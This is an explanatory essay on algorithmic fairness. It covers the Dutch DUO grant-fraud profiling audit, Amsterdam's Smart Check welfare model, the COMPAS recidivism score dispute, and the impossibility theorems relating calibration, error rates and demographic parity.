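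All three inputs were related to migration background. In 2014, 22% of grant recipients had a non-European migration background, meaning that they or a parent were born outside Europe. Their share was 63% in lower vocational education and 13% at university. It was about 42% among students who lived within a kilometre of their parents and 11% among those more than 50 kilometres away. Age partly offset the effect of these two inputs. Students over 25 were more likely than younger ones to have a non-European background, so the extra points for youth mostly went to students without one.

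### The audit

The disparity came to light in June 2023, when Dutch journalists reported a count by lawyers who had defended students against DUO. Of their 376 clients, 367 had a migration background. DUO then commissioned an investigation from Algorithm Audit, a foundation that tests algorithms for bias. The lawyers' figure was alarming but hard to interpret, because students who hire a lawyer are not a random sample of those DUO checks, and DUO held no data on students' origins that could settle the matter.

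Statistics Netherlands supplied the missing information in May 2024. It linked DUO's files to its own records and released counts for groups of students, without identifying individuals. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used these counts to examine the students who received the grant on 1 February, 248,650 in 2014 and 50,230 in 2019. The percentages below are calculated from the audit's counts and ratios for 2014.

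| | Non-European background | Dutch origin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as high risk | 28% | 14% | 2.0 |
| Selected for a check | 3.2% | 0.5% | 6.2 |
| Visited, with no misuse found | 1.3% | 0.4% | 3.0 |

These figures cover everyone who received the grant on that date, so sampling error cannot explain the gaps. The audit compared how often each group was selected, which is the comparison used in demographic parity.

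### The score and the staff

DUO's employees chose by hand which students to visit, working through each region's list from the highest score down. The ratio of 6.2 therefore reflects both the scores and the employees' choices.

We can roughly separate the effect of the risk scoring from the effect of staff selection. In 2014 staff selected about 5.6% of the students in the high-risk group and 0.4% of everyone else. If they had applied those rates equally to students of every origin, students with a non-European background would have been about 1.7 times as likely to face a check as students of Dutch origin. The rest of the gap arose after the scoring, because within the high-risk group staff were 5.5 times as likely to select students with a non-European background as students of Dutch origin.

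Part of that 5.5 may still come from the score, because staff started at the top of the list, where students with a non-European background were concentrated. But these students made up only 43.5% of the highest risk category, compared with 73.9% of the students whom staff picked from the high-risk group as a whole.

The 2019 figures show a similar pattern. By then most recipients were vocational students, because new students in higher education had lost the grant in 2015. Students with a non-European background were slightly less likely than those of Dutch origin to receive a high-risk score (a ratio of 0.9). DUO had no address for the parents of many students born abroad, and students whose distance from their parents' address was unknown scored zero. Staff still selected students with a non-European background 3.6 times as often as those of Dutch origin.

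Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, though it did not investigate how the disparity in manual selection arose. Staff followed written instructions that partly amounted to a second uniform rule. For example, the instructions excluded student houses from visits, and students with a migration background were less likely to live in one, according to NL Times' *Dutch education agency indirectly discriminated against students with diverse background* (2024). Staff also considered whether the student had registered with relatives, how many people lived at the address relative to its size, and how far it was from the parents' home, which meant that distance counted against a student twice.

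### What the visits found

According to the audit, inspectors visited 2,810 students in the 2014 group and reported misuse by 1,240 of them, 86% of whom had a non-European background. About 60% of visits to students with a non-European background ended in a finding of misuse, compared with about 17% of visits to everyone else. Someone who looked only at these rates might think they support DUO, and even conclude that it should have visited students with a non-European background more.

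The audit attributes most of the overrepresentation among students found in breach to excessive checking. Checking a group more often finds more offenders in it, but does not by itself raise the share of visits that find a breach. Ministerie van OCW's *Nto Brief Vervolgonderzoek CBS en Algorithm Audit naar controle uitwonendenbeurs* (2024), an internal education ministry memo, lists two other explanations: the outside firms that carried out the visits may have been biased, or misuse may have been more common in this group.

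The available data are not enough to decide between them. DUO had checked random samples of students in 2014 and 2017, but the samples were too small to compare misuse by origin. If inspectors had treated one group worse, one might expect more of that group's objections to succeed, but DUO upheld objections to its decisions equally often whatever the student's origin. This is weak evidence, because DUO was judging its own decisions using its own inspectors' reports. In court, students won one case in four, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*.

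Visits that find nothing wrong are a burden on honest students, and a student with a non-European background was three times as likely as one of Dutch origin to receive one.

### Indirect discrimination in European law

Under European law, what DUO did was indirect discrimination, which occurs when a neutral criterion or practice puts people with a protected trait at a particular disadvantage. Like disparate impact in American law, it does not require intent to discriminate. Holstege and colleagues give the example of a Spanish pension rule that treated part-time workers less favourably. In 2012 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the rule indirectly discriminated against women, who made up more than 80% of Spain's part-time workers.

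A disadvantage of this kind can be lawful if the organisation responsible shows that it had a legitimate aim and that its means were appropriate and necessary. A means is appropriate if it helps to achieve the aim, and necessary if nothing less harmful would achieve it.

DUO had a legitimate aim, since a government may check that grants go to the people entitled to them, but the means it used were not justified. Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024), a letter from the education minister to parliament, reports that in the random samples, age and type of education did not predict misuse well enough to justify their use. The minister concluded that these two inputs were neither suitable nor necessary for predicting misuse. The third input, distance, had some predictive value, but only over certain ranges and only for students in higher education.

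After 2015 only vocational students could newly qualify for the grant, so no input in the profile had been shown to be useful for them. Small samples can miss a real relationship, and a larger study might have shown that one of the inputs was useful. But the government had to justify the profile, and in more than ten years it had neither evaluated the selection process properly nor corrected it.

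The Dutch data protection authority also found no objective justification, and DataGuidance reports that it found that processing the students' data breached the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) went further and called the profiling both racial and socio-economic discrimination. The second charge concerns students whom an audit by origin can overlook, such as a vocational student of Dutch origin who lives near her parents and who also got a higher score for no good reason. In answers to the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2024), ministers said that type of education is not a protected ground under the Dutch General Equal Treatment Act.

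That Act has a larger gap. Bamenga and Soepboer (2024) pointed out in *Motie van de leden Bamenga en Soepboer* that the Act exempts unilateral acts of government, so students could not take their complaints to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. They had to rely on other law, including European human rights law, and usually needed a lawyer.

### Repayment and damages

The education minister stopped the risk profiling in June 2023, and DUO switched to random checks. On 1 March 2024 the minister and the head of DUO apologised for indirect discrimination. On 29 October a court in Overijssel ruled in a student's case that DUO had obtained its evidence unlawfully, because the selection was discriminatory, and could not use it. The court annulled DUO's decision because there was no other evidence.

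Two weeks later the government announced that it would reverse every fine and reclaimed grant that had resulted from the selection process between 2012 and June 2023. This covered about 10,000 students. The government set aside €61 million, of which €47 million was for the students and €14 million for administration.

In its *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026), sent on 2 April, the Ministerie van OCW accepted that the state also owed damages for the harm its decisions had caused. The ministry planned to offer €500 to each of about 12,000 people who had a home visit but no penalty, and €2,000 plus interest to each of the 10,000 who were penalised. Those who were penalised could instead have their losses assessed individually. Up to 4,000 people visited during pilots between 2009 and 2012 could also apply. The ministry expected the scheme to cost €80 million,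 about half of it for administration.

### Should people who broke the rules be paid?

Some of the 10,000 really were living with their parents, and the ministry acknowledged that they would also get their money back and receive damages. Two weeks after the announcement, member of parliament Boomsma (2026) objected in *Motie van het lid Boomsma*. He accepted that discrimination is intolerable and that people wrongly labelled as fraudsters deserve compensation, but he called it unjust to reward fraud and asked the government to limit its offer to those DUO had wrongly accused.

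The objection raises the question of whether selecting someone for a check can wrong them even if they are guilty. Suppose that 1,000 students in each of two groups falsely claim to live away from home, and that an agency checks 6% of the first group and 1% of the second. It catches 60 students from the first group and 10 from the second. All 70 broke the rule, so none can complain that the finding was false, but the 60 can complain that students who did the same thing and differed only in origin ran a sixth of the risk. That complaint is valid if like cases should be treated alike.

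This complaint is about unequal exposure, though, and it does not show that a guilty student should keep the grant. The agency could in principle answer it by catching more people in the other group. Honest students in the first group have the same complaint, because they faced the same higher risk of a visit, but most of them were never visited and will receive nothing.

The court's reason for excluding the evidence applies whether or not the student was honest. If the government could use evidence from a discriminatory search, it would have less reason to avoid another. Excluding the evidence protects everyone who might be searched, and guilty people benefit as a side effect.

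Boomsma's proposal would also be hard to carry out, because someone would have to work out who had been wrongly accused. The main evidence is the inspectors' reports, which the government can no longer rely on. The alternative is to ask former students to prove where they were sleeping in, say, 2013. Many honest people could not do so, and the ministry says it cannot establish the truth afterwards either.

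His objection is stronger against the size of the payments than against the repayments themselves. If the wrong was the selection and the intrusion, everyone who was visited suffered it, and a flat sum such as the €500 is reasonable whether or not they were honest. The larger sum partly compensates for the consequences of a penalty, and someone who deserved the penalty has a much weaker claim to that part. Paying €2,000 to all 10,000 makes sense mainly because the state destroyed its own means of telling who deserved the penalty and who didn't. The ministry seems to recognise the distinction, since it says a student's past conduct may count in an individual assessment.

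### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam wanted a model that would avoid mistakes like DUO's. Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun describe the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), part of a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city's caseworkers decided which welfare applications needed further investigation, and officials hoped a model, which they called Smart Check, could do this more consistently and with fewer needless investigations.

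Smart Check scored each application on 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, previous benefit claims and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid obvious proxies such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so that staff could see what raised a score. They trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. The city also consulted outside experts and a council that represents welfare recipients, which opposed the project.

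Unlike DUO, the city tested for disparities before using the model. It found that the first version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants, even though nationality was not an input. In response, the developers reweighted the training data.

Reweighting makes some past cases count more than others during training. Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders described a standard version in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (2012). Each case's weight is the expected share of cases with the same group and outcome if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by the actual share. Suppose a city investigated 1,000 cases, 500 from each of two groups, and found problems in 250 cases from group A and 150 from group B.

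| | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, problem found | 250 | 0.80 | 200 |
| Group A, no problem | 250 | 1.20 | 300 |
| Group B, problem found | 150 | 1.33 | 200 |
| Group B, no problem | 350 | 0.86 | 300 |

Investigators found problems in 40% of all cases, and weighting makes the rate 40% in each group. Inputs that merely reveal which group someone belongs to are then less useful to a model trained on the weighted cases. The method needs group membership to calculate the weights, but the finished model doesn't use it.

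Reweighting is a sensible correction if the original gap came from biased investigations. If the gap reflected a real difference in how often applications contain errors, the model learns something false from the weights, although a city might still accept that for the sake of equal treatment. The past investigations cannot show which is true, for the same reason that DUO's home visits could not. Reweighting also does not change the target, so the model still learns to predict what earlier investigators would have found.

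After reweighting, Amsterdam's model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants at similar rates on the test data. In 2023 the city piloted it for three months on about 1,600 real applications, but there the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others, and women more often than men.

Such a change has several possible causes. The weights balanced the past cases only across the groups the developers had chosen, and the method does not protect other groups. Changing the weights also changes how much each input contributes to everyone's score, so a correction for nationality can raise the scores of people unconnected to the original problem. The new applicants also differed from the people in the training data, who were included because someone had decided to investigate them. Chance may also have contributed, since a pilot of 1,600 applications yields few wrongly flagged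 people in any one group.

The model also failed at its main task. It flagged more applications for investigation than the caseworkers did but was no better at identifying the ones with errors. Distributing the model's own mistakes evenly would not have fixed this. In November 2023 the city ended the project, after spending about €500,000 on it.

### Repairing a rule

DUO's profile shows why removing the unjustified parts of a rule may not reduce a disparity. Age did not predict misuse well enough to justify including it in the score. But because students with a non-European background were older on average, the age points lowered their scores relative to other students'. If DUO had removed only age, the gap between the groups would have grown. Most of the gap in checks came from the staff's instructions, which even a perfect score would not have changed.

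Unlike DUO, Amsterdam measured its model's effects by group and corrected them, but it had to choose which groups to include and which kind of error to correct. Including more groups and kinds of error helps only up to a point, because equalising one measure of error can make it impossible to equalise another, as the dispute over the COMPAS risk score showed.

A government can also find warning signs of discrimination without knowing anyone's origin. Holstege and colleagues tested a method that sorts people into clusters by their recorded characteristics and looks for clusters that a rule treats very differently. In DUO's 2014 data, it found a cluster of 35,042 students. The profile had classified half of them as high risk, compared with 3% and 19% of students in the other two clusters. The statistics office's figures suggested that 41% of this cluster had a non-European background, compared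 with 10% and 17% in the others. The method cannot determine whether such a difference is discriminatory, but it could have prompted someone at DUO to look into it.

Random checks, which DUO adopted in 2023, give nearly every student the same chance of a visit, but they are inefficient. If 2% of students were misusing the grant, 1,000 random visits would find about 20 of them and disturb 980 honest people. The ministry therefore wants to return to risk-based checks, test the inputs for correlation with migration background, and have an independent expert review the algorithm. DUO could also keep visiting a random sample large enough to compare misuse across groups. Testing whether a new profile works requires visiting students chosen without regard to their score, and DUO's samples of 2014 and 2017 were too small to do this for students of different origins.

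## The COMPAS risk score and the fairness impossibility theorems

Amsterdam's developers corrected one disparity in their model and then found others. Measures of fairness can also conflict for purely arithmetical reasons, even when a model works as intended. Researchers proved this in 2016 during a dispute over COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. Both sides of the dispute were broadly correct. Journalists had shown that the score's mistakes fell more heavily on Black defendants than on white ones, and the developer replied that a high score indicated a similar likelihood of reoffending for both groups.

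### ProPublica's count

Northpointe, a company, developed COMPAS, which stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. In Broward County, Florida, most people booked into jail answer a questionnaire, and the software turns their answers into scores from 1 to 10 without using race as an input. The main score predicts whether someone will commit a new offence within two years. A score of 1 to 4 counts as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

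The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of everyone assessed in the county in 2013 and 2014 and matched them to later criminal records. Its article *Machine Bias*, published in May 2016, called the score only somewhat more accurate than a coin flip, since 61% of the people it rated likely to reoffend had a new arrest within two years. A companion article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, gives the counts by race. In the table below, "flagged" means a medium or high score and "reoffended" means a new arrest within two years. Because an arrest is not the same as a crime, the counts could mislead if police arrest one group more readily than another.

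| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among the people who did not reoffend, COMPAS flagged 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it gave a low score to 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants. Both kinds of error favoured white defendants. When ProPublica counted only high scores as flags, the false positive rate for Black defendants was three times the rate for white defendants.

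ProPublica mistakenly kept some reoffenders for whom it had less than two years of records, while dropping non-reoffenders in the same position. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) calculates that this raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. It also inflated the positive predictive values. But it hardly changed the disputed false positive and false negative rates, because the first is calculated only among people who did not reoffend and the second only among people who did, so neither depends on the relative sizes of the two groups.

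### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe argued that ProPublica had compared the wrong rates. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) explains that the company wanted to compare positive predictive values, which were similar for Black and white defendants. Equality on this measure is called predictive parity. Other critics of ProPublica defended COMPAS because it was calibrated. Chouldechova checked both claims against ProPublica's data and found that they roughly held.

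ProPublica answered that Northpointe was judging the score from the point of view of its customers, mainly judges, and that the score looked very different to defendants. A judge wants to know how likely a flagged defendant is to reoffend, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know how likely COMPAS is to flag her anyway.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that both sides could appeal to the principle of treating like cases alike. Northpointe counts two defendants as alike if they have the same score, while ProPublica counts them as alike if they go on to behave in the same way. Northpointe's version is easier to act on, since a judge can see the score but cannot know at the hearing who will reoffend. That doesn't make ProPublica's complaint less serious, because the 805 Black defendants in the second row of the table were rated higher risk and did not reoffend,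 even if nobody could have identified them in advance.

### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova proved that a score with predictive parity cannot also have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates if the groups' base rates differ. Her proof needs only the definitions of these quantities.

Take a group in which a share *p* of people reoffend. The score flags a share 1 − FNR of the reoffenders, where FNR is the false negative rate, so correct flags make up *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group. If the positive predictive value (PPV) is 0.7, there are three wrong flags for every seven correct ones. In general, the number of wrong flags is the number of correct flags multiplied by (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of people who do not reoffend, 1 − *p*, gives the false positive rate (FPR):

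*FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)*

If PPV and FNR are the same in two groups but the base rate *p* differs, FPR must differ too. The calculation below uses two invented groups of 1,000 people each, with base rates of 50% and 30%. In both groups, the score flags 70% of the people who reoffend, and about 70% of the people it flags reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
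| of whom flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| of whom flagged | 150 | 90 |
| Positive predictive value | 350/500 = 70% | 210/300 = 70% |
| False positive rate | 150/500 = 30% | 90/700 = 13% |

Raising group B's false positive rate to 30% to close the gap would wrongly flag 210 people in that group. To keep its predictive value at 70%, the score would then have to correctly flag 490 people, but only 300 people in group B reoffend. Lowering group A's false positive rate to 13% is possible, but at the same predictive value the score would catch only 30% of group A's reoffenders instead of 70%.

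In Broward County, the base rates of reoffending were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so some imbalance in error rates was unavoidable for any score that kept predictive parity. But the identity does not determine the size of the gap in false positive rates. Given the actual base rates and predictive values, a score that rated the same share of reoffenders high risk in each group would have had a false positive rate about 1.4 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9 because COMPAS rated a larger share of Black reoffenders high risk.

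Chouldechova also worked out how the gap affects penalties. If a flag adds a fixed amount to a penalty, then among people who do not reoffend, the average penalties of the two groups differ by that amount multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. For example, if a flag added 100 days in jail, then at ProPublica's rates Black defendants who would not have reoffended would spend an average of 21 more days in jail than their white counterparts.

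### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's identity applies once someone has chosen a cutoff. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, with no cutoff. They consider three conditions:

1. The score is calibrated in each group, so that of the people who get a score of 0.6, for example, 60% have the outcome.
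2. People who have the outcome get the same average score in each group.
3. People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in each group.

The theorem is that all three can hold together only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. A short argument shows why. Let *u* be the average score of people who have the outcome and *v* the average score of people who don't. By the second and third conditions, *u* and *v* are the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate *p*, so

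*p = p × u + (1 − p) × v*, which rearranges to *p × (1 − u) = (1 − p) × v*.

One way to satisfy this is perfect prediction, where everyone who has the outcome scores 1 (*u* = 1) and everyone else scores 0 (*v* = 0). Otherwise, *p*/(1 − *p*) equals *v*/(1 − *u*). That ratio is the same for both groups, so their base rates are equal.

When base rates are equal, a score can meet all three conditions, but not every score does. Giving everyone the base rate always meets them, though such a score is useless for telling people apart. Kleinberg and colleagues show that even meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The result also applies to human judgement, such as a judge estimating risks without a computer, because the proof makes no assumption about how the scores are produced.

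### Longer lists of criteria

Later work has extended the conflict to other pairs of criteria. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, a 2026 paper by Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak of the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, examines demographic parity and equalized odds. Suppose a rule flags 70% of the people who have the outcome and 30% of those who do not, in both groups. It will flag 50% of a group whose base rate is 50%, but only 42% of a group whose base rate is 30%. To also make the two selection rates equal, the rule would have to flag people with and without the outcome at the same rate. In the paper's example, a bank meets both criteria by preselecting 30% of the mortgage applicants who would repay and 30% of those who would not, which is in effect random selection.

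The paper recommends that auditors compare base rates before relying on demographic parity. This is useful advice for anyone who applies a test like the four-fifths rule, but comparing base rates requires trustworthy records of the outcome, and demographic parity is popular partly because it doesn't require them.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, May 2026) examines whether the problem is particular combinations of fairness criteria or reliance on any list of criteria. It cites a 2024 result by Stewart and colleagues that equal error rates conflict even with a weaker form of calibration. It then proves that no finite list of criteria can certify that a model is fair.

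Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.5, while half of the other group scores 0.2 and half scores 0.8. Both groups average 0.5, so they pass a test that compares average scores, but a threshold of 0.6 selects nobody from the first group and half of the second. An auditor could also compare selection rates at 0.6, but groups that pass both tests can still differ at other thresholds.

In the general proof, the difference between the groups' data is a vector, and each criterion measures the length of that vector in one direction. A model satisfies a criterion when that length is zero. The space has infinitely many directions, so a finite set of criteria cannot cover them all. If the groups' data differ at all, the vector is not zero, and the model violates a criterion that measures along it. Unlike the earlier theorems, this one holds even when base rates are equal.

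The theorem is a good reason to distrust a certificate that lists the tests a model has passed. It is weaker as a claim about fairness, because it counts any difference between the groups' data as a possible violation, and many differences do not matter morally. For example, if one group's applicants submit their forms earlier in the day, some criterion will detect it, even though the difference is harmless. Matsui Smola and Smola also show that, under standard mathematical assumptions, the largest difference that can escape a well-chosen list shrinks as the list grows, so a long list is more useful than a short one.

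### One threshold for everyone

Some researchers think equal error rates were never a sensible goal. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) argues that a decision-maker should usually estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then apply one threshold to everybody. The decision-maker sets the threshold by weighing the harm of detaining someone against the benefit of preventing a crime. If preventing a crime does twice as much good as a detention does harm, a judge should detain people whose risk is at least 50%.

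A single threshold produces different error rates for the two groups when their risk is distributed differently. In the following invented figures, each person's score exactly matches their risk.

| Risk of reoffending | People in group A | People in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 300 | 100 |
| 60% | 300 | 150 |
| 20% | 400 | 750 |

With a threshold of 50%, the judge detains 600 people from group A, including 180 of the 500 who would not have reoffended, or 36%. The judge detains 250 people from group B, including 80 of the 680 who would not have reoffended, or 12%. The judge has applied the same standard to everyone and has not misjudged anyone's risk. The rates differ because more of group A's members have a risk above the threshold, including members who would not have reoffended.

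A false positive rate can also fall without benefiting the people it is supposed to protect. Suppose the police arrested another 500 people from group A, each with a 20% risk of reoffending, and the judge released them all. Of these, 400 would not reoffend, so group A's false positive rate would fall from 36% to 20%, even though the judge would still be detaining the same 180 people who would not reoffend.

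The objection to using the false positive rate as a target is serious, but the case for a single threshold also has weak points, which Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge. It assumes that the risk estimates are right and that an error does the same harm whoever suffers it. They also show that calibration is easy to abuse. A bank that wants to avoid lending to a minority can ignore applicants' incomes and credit histories and score them only by neighbourhood. If borrowers of every race default at the same rate within each neighbourhood, the score is calibrated, but the bank can still turn away creditworthy applicants who live in neighbourhoods with high default rates.

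### Separate thresholds

The judge in the example could instead set a separate threshold for each group, raising group A's to 70%. The judge would then detain 300 people from group A, of whom 60 would not have reoffended, and group A's false positive rate would be 12%, the same as group B's. The 300 people from group A with a 60% risk would go free, and 180 of them would reoffend. People from group B with the same risk would stay in jail.

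The false negative rates would still differ, at 52% in group A and 47% in group B. In 2016 Moritz Hardt and colleagues, who introduced equalized odds, published a method for making both error rates equal. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, 2017) note that the method relies on randomised rules, which flag people with certain scores at random. Two people from the same group with the same score can then get different decisions, so the rule is no longer uniform even within a group.

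Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that if a policymaker wants to prevent as much violent crime as possible, net of the costs of detention, the best rule applies one risk threshold to everyone. If the policymaker also requires demographic parity or equal false positive rates, the best rule uses a separate threshold for each group. For example, it might detain white defendants who score above 4 but Black defendants only if they score above 6. In the Broward County data, they found that meeting these fairness criteria substantially reduced public safety, while ignoring them produced stark racial disparities.

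It is not obvious which group is harmed. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that victims of violent crime usually know the offender, so group A's own community would see most of the extra releases and most of the extra offences. In the United States, a court that set thresholds by race would also classify people by race, which automatically triggers strict scrutiny under the Constitution.

Recent evidence suggests that setting a separate threshold for each group often narrows a large gap in selection rates but can widen a small one. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested a widely used tool that sets these thresholds for a finished model. The study ran eight evaluations in areas such as criminal justice, lending and health care, with two or three kinds of model in each. Where selection rates initially differed by more than 20 percentage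 points, the tool narrowed the gap in 9 of 14 cases. Where they differed by less than 5 points, it widened the gap in 3 of 4.

The first result is better than its five failures suggest, because four of them came from very small groups, such as the seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant in the COMPAS test data. Among groups of at least 30 people, the tool narrowed the gap for every COMPAS model, in one case from 39 points to 19. The fifth failure disappeared when Narla chose the thresholds on records outside the model's training data. The evidence for the second result is weak. Two of the three cases that got worse compared types of business applying for farm loans, not groups of people, and in the third the gap grew by a tenth of a percentage point.

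The consumer loans in the study show how a model can reach parity without helping anyone. One model had flagged borrowers in the lowest income quarter as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. After the correction the ratio was close to 1, but the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every quarter, up from under 4%, although only 20% of borrowers in the data defaulted. An auditor who looked only at the ratio would have missed this increase and recorded a success. Part of the increase comes from the tool's settings, which also changed what the thresholds were meant to optimise.

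### The same score for men and women

COMPAS also shows how ignoring a protected trait can harm a group. Northpointe offered a version of the test designed for women, but Broward County did not use it. According to ProPublica, 47.5% of the women with a high score reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. Corbett-Davies and Goel found the same pattern across the whole scale, with women who scored 7 reoffending about as often as men who scored 5.

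Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, so a score that leaves out sex overstates women's risk. A judge who relied on such a score would detain some women while releasing men who were more likely to reoffend.

Allen Downey's data analysis tutorial *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) splits ProPublica's 7,214 defendants by sex instead of race and keeps the same definition of a flag.

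| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 47% | 36% |
| False positive rate | 32% | 32% |
| False negative rate | 37% | 39% |
| Positive predictive value | 64% | 51% |

The pattern by sex is nearly the reverse of the pattern by race. The error rates that ProPublica compared are almost equal for men and women, while the predictive values that Northpointe compared are far apart. So by ProPublica's measure COMPAS was unfair to Black defendants but not to women, and by Northpointe's measure the opposite is true. Anyone who thinks the score was unfair to both groups can't justify that view with either measure alone.

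In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant argued that the use of sex in his COMPAS assessment violated his right to due process. The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed, holding that using sex made the assessment more accurate and that this benefited both defendants and the justice system. As Corbett-Davies and Goel note, the court did not decide whether the practice also satisfied the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. That question would have been harder, because in 1976 the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 and men only at 21, even though the state had statistics about young men's drinking.

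Using group membership to make predictions more accurate does not always help the disadvantaged group. ProPublica found that Black defendants reoffended somewhat more often than white defendants in every risk category, so a version of COMPAS that took race into account would probably have raised Black defendants' scores. Whether it would also have predicted crime more accurately depends on whether arrests measure crime equally well for both groups.

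### Which equality matters?

The theorems rule out some combinations of criteria but don't establish which criterion to keep. Philosophers have tried to settle this by asking how each criterion relates to fairness. The account of their arguments here comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Brian Hedden considered eleven statistical criteria and concluded in 2021 that only calibration within groups is necessary for fairness. He argues that if a score of 0.6 is stronger evidence of reoffending for one group than another, using it treats people differently because of their group. He tests the other criteria on an imaginary case in which the groups are just the people in two rooms.

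He uses a simple example with coins. Each person holds a coin labeled with its chance of landing heads, and a program predicts heads whenever that chance is above 50%. In room A, ten coins have an 80% chance and ten have a 20% chance. In room B, all twenty have a 60% chance. If the coins land as expected, ten coins in room A land tails, and the program wrongly predicts heads for two of them, a false positive rate of 20%. In room B, eight coins land tails and the program gets all eight wrong, a rate of 100%. Predictive parity fails too, since predictions of heads are right 80% of the time in room A and 60% in room B. Yet the program uses all the relevant information and ignores which room anyone is in, so it is hard to see how it could be unfair to room B.

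The coin example is a persuasive argument against the view that unequal error rates are always unfair. It counts equally against Northpointe's original defence, which relied on predictive parity. Its implications for race are less clear, because the coins' biases don't result from past mistreatment of the people in a particular room. Several philosophers argue that this kind of history matters. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone, for instance, hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably worsening its predictions for others.

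In her 2025 reply, Lily Hu challenges the claim that a calibrated score means the same thing for everyone. People belong to many groups at once, and a score that is calibrated for one pair of groups will not be calibrated for all the others unless it is perfectly accurate. COMPAS, for example, was roughly calibrated by race in Broward County but not by sex, so a score of 7 did not mean the same thing for a Black woman as for a Black man.

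Hedden's defenders could restrict the calibration requirement to groups that someone can identify in advance. Without such a restriction, the requirement is absurdly strict, because the people who will reoffend are also a group, and all of them reoffend whatever their score. Benjamin Eva, who also sees fairness as a matter of accuracy, says that we usually care only about socially significant groups, such as those defined by race and sex. This is a sensible reply, but it means that someone has to make a moral decision about which groups count before anyone can use calibration to judge whether a score is fair.

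Eva's own criterion, from 2022, requires differences between groups' average scores to reflect differences between their base rates. He thinks it would be unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when one is riskier. Any score that meets the calibration condition of Kleinberg and colleagues satisfies this criterion, because its average in each group equals that group's base rate. But so does a score that gives every member of a group the group's base rate and ignores everything else about them, which most people would consider a clear case of unfair stereotyping. The criterion is therefore far too weak to be a sufficient condition for fairness. Treating it as a necessary condition conflicts with the common view that it is fair for airports to screen every passenger's bag.

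The philosophers Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King focus on the harm that errors do. They argue that fairness requires caring equally about each group, and they compare the groups' ratios of false positives to false negatives. If officials tolerate many wrongful detentions to prevent one wrongful release in one group but not in the other, they seem to value the groups' interests differently. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS wrongly flagged 805 Black defendants and failed to flag 532 who reoffended, a ratio of 1.5. For white defendants the ratio was 0.8.

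Deborah Hellman agrees that such a difference is a warning sign but denies that it proves unfairness, because the ratio also depends on the base rate. The invented judge who detained everyone with a risk above 50% weighed the two kinds of error identically for everyone, yet made 180 false positives and 80 false negatives in group A, a ratio of 2.3, and 80 false positives and 150 false negatives in group B, a ratio of 0.5. Ratios like these would give an investigator good reason to ask how the officials chose their threshold, but would not by themselves show that the officials cared less about group A.

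Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend a single threshold, but their formula also supports Robert Long's proposal to vary the threshold when errors harm one group more than another. If detention does twice as much harm to members of one group, perhaps because they are more likely to lose a job or a home, the risk at which detention becomes worthwhile also doubles. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that unequal harms could justify separate thresholds. The remaining disagreement is mostly about facts, such as how much harm a week in jail does to different people, and about who may take group membership into account when estimating that harm.

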